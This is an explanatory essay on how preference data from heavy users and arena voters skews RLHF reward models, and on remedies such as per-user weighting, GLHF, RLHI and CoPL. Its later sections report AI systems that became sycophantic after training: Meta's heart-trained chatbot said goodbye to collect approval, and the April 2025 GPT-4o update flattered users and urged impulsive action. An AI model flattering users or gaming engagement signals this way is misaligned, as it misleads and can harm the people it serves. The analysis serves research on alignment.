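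The researchers counted as heavy users anyone who ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and kept them in that group for the rest of the study. They compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same feature. The results describe only the English conversations of unusually active voice users. In a preliminary sample of about 399,000 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text, so the rate in typed conversations is probably much lower.

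Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users. The heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to see ChatGPT as a friend, but only a minority of each group did. The groups differed more clearly in behaviour, as the heavy users' conversations contained more emotional cues of every kind.

A separate randomised trial followed 981 people for 28 days. The heaviest users, such as those in the top tenth, tended to show more signs of emotional dependence and report less socialising. This correlation doesn't show which came first, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

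Long conversations can also appear more emotional than they are. When researchers classify each message separately and mark a conversation if any message has an emotional cue, every extra message is another chance for a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message, they would wrongly mark 3% of three-message conversations but 33% of 40-message ones. Phang and colleagues adjusted for this problem in a further analysis. They classified each of the three million ChatGPT conversations as a whole.

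The study didn't examine who clicks feedback buttons. If heavy users click as often per message as everyone else, their preferences will strongly affect how a model responds to emotional messages, even if they have little effect on the data overall. Users who rely on the chatbot for comfort might well reward warmth and reassurance more than others do.

### Who votes in public arenas

Public arenas publish much more about the judgments they collect than chatbot companies do. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site doesn't recruit a balanced sample of voters or assign them prompts. The voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots, want to test a new model or need free access to one.

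Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe these users as skewing towards developers and liking puzzles and maths problems. They cite a released set of 33,000 conversations that has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. This is weak evidence of a skew, because most people probably ask more about Star Trek than about Chaucer. A clearer difference from ordinary use is the site's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, which excludes requests about long documents.

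The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% of prompts to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A model trained on arena data from one spring could therefore learn from a noticeably different group of people than a model trained on data from the following winter.

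Voters also repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn prompts the site had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the data by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Lee found almost no repeats in arena data, but he looked for them only within each pair of models, and the site removes duplicates from at least some of the data it releases. The repeats could come from a few persistent testers or from many people trying the same well-known puzzle. Coordinated groups of users could influence models trained on feedback.

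### Unequal access to arena data

AI companies can learn from arena data too. When a company serves a model to the arena through its own API, it receives every prompt that the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues used public records and their own samples, covering two million votes and 243 models, to estimate how much each company received. They measured this by the share of contests in which its models took part:

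| Models | Estimated share of arena data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary | 61.4% |
| Open-weight (83 models) | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source (41 models) | 8.9% |

OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's prompts and Google 19.2%. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of contests, while models from Reka, a smaller company, reached at most 3.3%. Companies could also receive more prompts by testing several unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

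These are shares of prompts, not votes. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers can request 20% of the data from their models' contests, including the votes. Prompts are useful even without votes, because a company can collect its own comparisons on them.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful arena data is for training by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of examples from the arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

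| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. They may be right, but the model may also have improved on other people's open-ended requests, such as those for writing or advice, which multiple-choice questions don't test. The experiment used ordinary supervised training, so it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from the votes.

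Arena disputes several of these claims in a published reply. It points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. This is a fair objection. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena's rankings, but this could weaken once companies train on similar prompts.

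Arena also says that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

On unequal treatment, Arena says any company may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, which it says was two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. It also confirms it shows the best models more often, to give users a better experience. That may be a good reason, but the practice still gives the most successful companies more data.

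The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains by testing many versions and releasing the one with the highest score. Even among equally good versions, one will score highest by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but Arena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. Arena's estimate seems more realistic for luck alone, but it doesn't cover real differences between versions.

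Those differences matter more for whose preferences shape the model. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier response from Arena for not addressing the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the best score. If a company uses such scores to choose between a terse version and a chatty one, Arena voters help decide which one everyone else gets, even if the company never trains on their votes.

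## How unequal shares shift the reward, and how to correct them

When a small group supplies most of the comparisons, its members' requests determine where the reward model has enough examples to be accurate. Their choices also determine which answer the model scores higher when people disagree.

Suppose the tenant asks whether she should stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the heating. An agreeable answer supports her plan, and a cautious one warns that she could lose her home. A thousand users have compared pairs of answers like these:

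| Group | Users | Comparisons per user | Share of comparisons | Choose the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 (10%) | 54 | 60% | 80% of the time |
| Other users | 900 (90%) | 4 | 40% | 35% of the time |

If every comparison counts equally, support for the agreeable answer is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% = 62%. If every user counts equally, support is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 35% = 39.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures correspond to score gaps of +0.49 and −0.43, so the weighting determines which answer the reward model prefers.

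### Coverage and taste

More data can fix poor coverage. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and would choose one of two answers 62% of the time. With only ten comparisons about that kind of request, the less popular answer would win 13% of the time and tie 18% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, it would almost never win.

More data from the same mix of people can't fix a skew in taste. As comparisons accumulate, the estimate converges on 62%, although the average user's figure is 39.5%.

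The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem either. On randomly chosen held-out comparisons, a reward model that favours the agreeable answer is right 62% of the time and one that favours the cautious answer 38%, so a developer would keep the first. But if the test gave each user equal weight, the first model would be right only 39.5% of the time and the second 60.5%.

The two problems often occur together in real data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on different parts of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They tested how often each model picked the more helpful response to an ordinary request, and how often it scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one.

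| Training comparisons | Picks the more helpful response | Prefers the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at judging helpfulness, partly because it had seen few ordinary requests. The annotators had also applied a different standard. The experiment changed the requests and the standard together, so it can't separate the two causes.

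Developers can improve coverage by giving more weight to the training examples that matter for a particular use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to reward models trained on preference data from mixed sources. The developer still has to choose the target data, and if those data also come mostly from heavy users, the weights will reproduce those users' tastes.

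### How 62% becomes 99%

The policy's exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and a share *p* of the weighted comparisons favour the agreeable one, the policy's odds of giving that answer are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{agreeable})}{\pi(\text{cautious})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the policy would give the agreeable answer exactly as often as people chose it. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power:

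| Weighting | Support for the agreeable answer | Odds in the data | Policy's odds | Policy gives the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 62% | 1.63 to 1 | 134 to 1 | 99% |
| By user | 39.5% | 0.65 to 1 | 0.014 to 1 | 1% |

The enlargement happens because the objective treats the score as an amount of value. In the original comparisons, a gap of +0.49 meant that 62% favoured the higher-scoring answer and 38% favoured the other. But expected reward rises by the same amount for every percentage point of probability that the policy moves to the higher-scoring answer, so maximising it doesn't stop at 62%. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift, and a small β makes that penalty weak.

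*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which two groups prefer different answers and one group is larger by an arbitrarily small margin. When the penalty is negligible, RLHF produces a policy that always gives the larger group's answer. So does Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no rival beats in head-to-head comparisons. A slight change in the groups' sizes can therefore reverse the model's behaviour. A penalty makes the change more gradual, but an answer with 51% support is still given 60% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.01.

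### Pooling as a Borda count

With more than two possible responses, the pooled reward model can favour one that loses a direct vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the person's identity. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its chance of winning a pairwise comparison, averaged over all the responses, with its chance against itself counted as 50%.

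The proof looks at the scores that minimise the loss. At that point, ignoring a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large, every response *a* satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } c)$$

The left side adds up the reward model's predicted chances that *a* beats each other response, and the right side adds up the actual chances. The scores only have to make these two totals equal, so individual predictions can still be wrong. A response with a higher total gets a higher score.

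Suppose people compare a firm, a polite and a vague letter to the tenant's landlord. Sixty percent rank them firm, polite, vague. Another 30% rank them polite, vague, firm, and the last 10% rank them vague, polite, firm. These rankings produce the same win rates as an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in one of their proofs:

| Letter | Against firm | Against polite | Against vague | Borda count |
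|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Polite | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Vague | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The firm letter beats both of the others, but the polite letter has the highest Borda count because it beats the vague one by a wide margin. The fitted scores put the polite letter 0.15 above the firm one, which implies that people choose the firm letter over the polite one 46% of the time. They actually choose it 60% of the time. If all three letters are equally likely at the start, a policy with β = 0.1 writes the polite letter 81% of the time and the firm one 19%.

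Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the person making it. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. Counting every user equally wouldn't fix this, because low-income students would still be a minority.

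Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a sixth of the firm letter's supporters claimed to prefer the vague letter to the polite one, the firm letter would win. Ordinary users probably don't know enough about the training data to try this, but a coordinated group might, and it would need fewer members if each contributed many comparisons.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF a language model can write endless responses, and those responses change as training data comes in. The theorem is therefore better evidence that pooling can pick the wrong answer than of how often it does.

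### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda count depends on which responses are compared, so the developer's choice of candidates can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. If the model adds two near-copies of the polite letter, many of that letter's comparisons are against the copies, which it beats only half the time. Its Borda count falls to 0.56 and the firm letter's rises to 0.58, so the firm letter wins.

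This could matter in practice, because language models often give several versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that near-duplicates can change the rewards that standard RLHF learns. It proposes a loss that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

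In the example, each version of the polite letter would get a third of the usual weight, and the polite letter would win again. The correction makes the result stable, but it doesn't make the reward model give the highest reward to the letter that wins every direct vote. The developer also has to decide when two responses count as duplicates. Two letters that differ only in their deadline have almost the same wording, but one may be more useful to the tenant.

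### What comparisons can't recover

Suppose the heavy users chose the agreeable answer 99.9% of the time instead of 80%. If each user had equal weight, average support for it would be 41.5%, and the reward model would score the cautious answer 0.34 higher. But if the developer fitted a separate score gap for each user and averaged the gaps, the agreeable answer would lead by 0.13, because the heavy users' strong preference would outweigh the others' mild one.

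That average is a debatable measure, because someone who chooses very consistently may care a lot or may simply read carefully. But even with unlimited data, a developer who wants to maximise average benefit can't always tell from pooled comparisons which answer would do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that make identical choices but benefit most, on average, from different answers.

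Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They give each user a utility from 0 to 1 for each response, and assume that the user chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(γ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))). A larger γ means that choices follow utilities more consistently. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the policy's penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

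$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\gamma}}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}$$

| γ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |

More consistent choices make the problem worse. When people waver between similar answers, the share who choose each one gives some information about how strongly they feel. If they always choose the answer they like better, a slight preference produces the same data as a strong one.

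NLHF achieves this lowest possible distortion. RLHF's distortion is at least about γ when γ is large, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with γ, and it can be unbounded if the developer samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These are worst cases, so a real dataset could do much better. The analysis also assumes that every user supplies the same number of comparisons. NLHF would choose the firm letter, which beats both others, but it wouldn't correct the heavy users' influence in the rent example. It would still choose the agreeable answer there, because 62% of comparisons favour it.

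### Caps and equal weights

The simplest remedy is to limit how many comparisons each user can supply. In the rent example, different caps would have these effects:

| Cap per user | Comparisons kept | Heavy users' share | Support for the agreeable answer | Policy gives the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 60% | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 5,600 | 36% | 51% | 61% |
| 10 | 4,600 | 22% | 45% | 11% |
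| 4 | 4,000 | 10% | 39.5% | 1% |

A cap works only if it's low enough. InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user would have no effect here, because the heaviest users have only 54 comparisons. The policy is also very sensitive to changes in support when support is nearly even. Lowering the cap from 20 to 10 changes support by six percentage points but the policy by 50.

The developer can give each user equal weight and still keep all 9,000 comparisons by multiplying each heavy user's losses by 1/54 and each other user's by 1/4. This makes the estimate somewhat noisier, because most of the weight now falls on people with only four comparisons each. If all comparisons were independent, the standard error of the support figure would rise from about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. That increase is small compared with the 22.5-point error the weighting removes, but noise could be a bigger problem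 for rare requests, where the developer has only a handful of users.

Equal weights have other drawbacks. A person who clicks once without reading has as much influence as someone who made 54 careful choices, and a person with ten accounts has ten times the influence of a person with one. Filtering out careless users could bring back the original problem. If a strict version of Cai and Li's method kept only the heavy users, support for the agreeable answer would be 80%.

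Neither remedy counts people who never compare answers, and both depend on user IDs or codes that link one person's comparisons.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Equal weights favour the 90%, so the heavy users almost never get the answer they usually prefer. A developer could instead try to make the worst-served group as well off as possible.

One way to correct for unequal shares is to minimise the largest training loss of any group. If the reward model must use one score gap for everybody, raising the gap reduces the heavy users' loss and increases the other users' loss. The two losses are equal when the gap is zero, so the larger loss is smallest there. The policy then gives each answer half the time. This has the same effect as giving the heavy users, who are 10% of the population, a third of the weight.

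The table shows how often the policy gives people the answer they would choose:

| Training method | Heavy users | Other users | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per comparison | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Equal weight per user | 21% | 65% | 60% |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate policy for each group | 80% | 65% | 66% |

The average user does ten percentage points worse when the method protects the worst-off group than when each user has equal weight. Protecting that group also makes the model choose its answer to a question about eviction at random, with even odds. The method is therefore less suitable for advice than for something like tone, where neither option is wrong.

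The choice of groups is just as important. If the developer divided users by age and every age group had the same mix of heavy and other users, protecting the worst-off age group would change nothing. Noise can also make the method fail. If a group clicked at random, its loss would be lowest when the reward gap was zero, so protecting that group would prevent the reward model from learning any preference.

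Serving each group differently avoids much of the trade-off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that overlap, such as people over 65 and people who work from home. Its method, GLHF, keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes of all the user's groups, collects one comparison from the user, and updates those groups' mixes. The final policy averages the policies from every round. With enough data, it achieves the best distortion that any method can guarantee for every group at once.

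Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from these ratings, then used other people's ratings to measure how well the resulting policy served six groups. Distortion here is the value a group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees divided by the value it gets from the policy, so a distortion of 1.28 means the group got 78% of the possible value.

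| Policy | Distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

The two methods that served everyone the same mix increased average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than before training. The worst-served group would have been better off with a random coffee than with either method. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue as 16 different personas. GLHF again did best, at 1.07 against 1.36 for NLHF. The random policy did worst this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

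These small tests use a handful of fixed responses and don't train a language model. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a sample of the data, so the figures may not apply to other groups. The method also requires each person's group memberships, both in training and for every response. The error depends on the number of users in the group, so a developer needs ten times as many users overall to get the same precision for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

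A developer with no information about users or groups can still look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, then judged responses by the bottom of that range. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, one model preferred the harmful response for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 32.1% when it used the average score. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

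This caution favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, one option, corresponding to the firm letter, is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. A second, corresponding to the polite letter, is worth 3 to most people and 1 to a few. A third, corresponding to the vague letter, is worth 2 to everyone. The third option is worth the least on average, but it wins if options are judged by their worst outcome.

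### RLHI

A developer can also give the model information about the individual user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. This summary, called a persona, is then part of the model's context during training and when it writes new answers.

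Jin and colleagues first used personas to study 5,000 WildChat users:

| Preference | Share | Opposite preference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level answers | 59.8% | Answers for beginners | 24.1% |
| Extensive answers | 49.9% | Concise answers | 36.0% |
| Serious tone | 84.5% | Casual tone | 4.9% |
| Structured answers | 77.1% | Free-form answers | 9.1% |

A language model inferred these preferences, so they may not match what the users would say. But if they are roughly right, a pooled model that learned the majority's preference for extensive answers would disappoint more than a third of users.

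RLHI creates comparisons in two ways. The first, user-guided rewrites, applies when a user repeats a request with feedback, as the tenant did when she asked for a firmer letter. Such messages made up 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat and 83% of those after the fifth turn. The model uses the feedback to rewrite its earlier response. The rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

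The second, user-based rewards, covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, and an existing reward model scores them with the persona in its input. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The user judges neither, so the label depends on how accurate the persona is and how well the reward model uses it.

Both versions train the policy with DPO, adding the persona *p* to the context:

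$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen response and *y*⁻ the rejected one. If one user's persona includes a preference for short letters and another's includes a preference for long ones, their comparisons no longer have to push the reward for the same response in opposite directions.

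Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on English WildChat conversations. They kept only users who gave meaningful feedback and had at least three conversations, so there was enough material to infer a persona. They also removed conversations of more than ten turns and users with more than 100 conversations, many of whom were probably running scripts. To avoid training on ChatGPT's responses, they had Llama write new ones, so some user feedback refers to text that is no longer in the conversation.

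To test the models, they took 100 users with at least ten conversations each and held out the last five. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new response with ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new response for its fit with the persona, for following instructions, and overall:

| Model | Fit with persona | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
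| Original Llama, with persona | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made without feedback, with persona | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Trained with a general reward, with persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites, with persona | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| RLHI, user-based rewards, with persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Showing the persona to an untrained model barely helped. Most of the overall improvement came from training with a general reward, which had no information about the user and raised the score to 48.4%. User-based rewards raised it another four points. Ten people who compared responses under the same conditions preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they were stand-ins for the original users, and the comparison didn't include the model trained with the general reward.

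Personalisation didn't harm general performance. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained with user-based rewards had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the model trained with the general reward, and the two were almost equal on Arena-Hard. In a separate test without personas, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out where maths solutions went wrong. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

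Jin and colleagues filtered the raw feedback, using an existing reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original and removing other low-quality examples. The user-guided rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. A general reward model therefore still strongly influences which users' feedback is used, and may well discard requests for unusual styles.

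Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. The model received personas in both cases, so knowing who gave the feedback didn't make up for having too few people. WildReward found a similar advantage for reward models trained on data from more users.

### CoPL for users with few labels

RLHI needs enough messages from a user to describe them. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) handles users who have given only a few comparisons by using data from others with similar tastes, as film recommendation systems do.

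CoPL (collaborative preference learning) starts with a graph that links each user to the responses they chose and rejected. The graph indirectly connects two users with no responses in common if both overlap with a third. A neural network passes information along these links to give each user an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their tastes. The reward model then uses the embedding to select one of eight experts, which are small sets of adjustable weights, and adds it to a set that all users share.

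CoPL adapts to a new user without further training. Given about eight comparisons from that user, it finds existing users who liked the same responses and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences better match the new user's choices.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users in two or four equal groups. Each group valued something different, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each user supplied eight comparisons when there were two groups and 16 when there were four. These are the results with a 2-billion-parameter model:

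| Reward model | Accuracy, two groups | Accuracy, four groups | Accuracy for new users, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.8% | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% | 61.6% |
| Separate model for each group | 64.5% | 61.5% | 61.3% |

The pooled model's overall accuracy doesn't show where it fails. With two groups, it was right on 74.5% of the pairs where they agreed but 49.9% of those where they disagreed, because a single score can't do better than chance when two groups of equal size want opposite answers. CoPL nearly matched separate models that were given each user's group, and it lost little accuracy when the number of comparisons varied between users.

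Real users would probably be harder to group than the simulated ones, who had one clear priority each. A tenant may want firmness in a letter and reassurance in a chat. CoPL's graph also needs several people to judge the same responses. In the two-group test, each pair had about three judgments on average, but in an ordinary chat product a response usually goes to one person. The graph would then have few links between users unless the company showed the same pairs to many of them.

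The company would also have to keep a record of which responses each person liked. A persona or embedding can reveal sensitive information even without a name, for example that someone regularly wants comfort or prefers religious answers. Removing user IDs before training would protect privacy but make both methods impossible.

### Giving each user the answer they like

With a separate policy for each group, 66% of answers match the user's choice, more than with any of the pooled methods. But in the rent example, heavy users almost always hear that they should stop paying, while everyone else hears that they could lose their home, even though the law is the same for both groups. The length of a letter is a matter of taste, but whether a risky plan is sensible doesn't depend on what users prefer to hear.

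RLHI's instructions for rewriting a response require the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. This would probably stop some dangerous advice, but the rule doesn't mention flattery, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether personas make flattery more common. If a persona includes "prefers encouragement", the model might just adopt a warmer tone, which is harmless, or it might praise a bad business plan.

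*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes limiting agreement directly. It traces how a preference for agreement in the comparisons enters the reward and then grows during training. Its correction prevents the policy from agreeing with users' stated views more often than it did before training. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In the rent example, the agreeable answer could not rise above its starting share of 50%, however many comparisons the heavy users supplied. The same limit would also apply if the tenant's plan were legal and the agreeable answer were correct.

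## What models trained on users' reactions learned to do

In the rent example, heavy users' taste for agreement can produce a model that almost always agrees, but this is only a calculation. Meta and OpenAI have trained models on the reactions of real users, and several researchers have used simulated users. When a model changes after such training, the cause could be who gave the feedback, what the signal measured, or how hard the developer optimised for it. Each cause needs a different remedy. For instance, giving every user equal weight won't help if everyone uses the feedback button to say goodbye.

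### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of responses get one. Hearts are most common in what Meta calls AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing, and people often give them to end a conversation warmly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

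Meta chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. The comparison adjusts for how many messages people sent on the first day, but people who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and returned more often.

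The training data contained a million responses, each with up to ten turns of history. Meta raised the share of responses with a heart from about 0.1% to 10%. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer to someone who never uses the button got the same label as a bad one.

The reward model scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably came from recognising the kind of conversation, since a reply to a thank-you message is more likely to get a heart than most replies, however good they are. Meta tested whether labels on unrelated responses can teach a reward model to compare two responses to the same request. It kept one response at random from each of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and accuracy fell by only 3%. But the good and bad examples in that test came from the same mix of requests, whereas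 responses with and without hearts come from different mixes, so a reward model trained on hearts can more easily learn to score the warmth of the conversation instead of the quality of the response.

Meta then trained three versions of the policy. All of them used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on the heart reward. Meta randomly assigned users to a version:

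| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. With the largest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish.

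Meta reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The larger drop, 0.25 points, is a real but modest loss that corresponds to annotators preferring the original version's response about 56% of the time.

The goodbyes may also have raised the share of messages that got a heart by shortening conversations, without making users any happier. Suppose one conversation in 200 gets a heart, and the average conversation shrinks from five turns to four. The share of messages with a heart then rises 25%, from 0.1% to 0.125%, with no extra hearts. Meta doesn't report how conversation length changed, so it isn't clear how much of the gain this explains.

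The smaller gain, about 1,097 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000, is less certain than it looks from Meta's p-value of 0.034. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. If correlation between a user's reactions increased the variance by only 17% (a design effect of 1.17), the p-value would rise above 0.05. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough. The 28% gain is much more certain and would stay significant up to a design effect of about 9.

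All three versions drew on the same data, so the differences between them come from how heavily Meta weighted hearts in training. The model learned to say goodbye because of what hearts measure, not because of their weight. Chai's reward for longer conversations would have discouraged goodbyes.

Heart rates rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts were already common, so people who use the chatbot for company probably had a lot of influence on the model. This is hard to confirm because Meta did not train another version on hearts from a different mix of users.

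### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a more public failure, but less is known about its causes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

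The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

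Adding one reward can weaken another even if the developer leaves the original reward model alone. Suppose the primary reward model scores the cautious answer to the tenant's rent question 0.2 points above the agreeable one, while a reward model trained on thumbs scores the agreeable answer a full point higher. The two weights add up to 1, both answers start out equally likely, and β is 0.1. The exact solution is then:

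| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the cautious answer | Policy gives the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 69% |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 40% |
| 0.3 | −0.16 | 17% |

OpenAI's account doesn't include its weights, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show how a modest new signal could reverse a behaviour that the old reward had barely kept under control.

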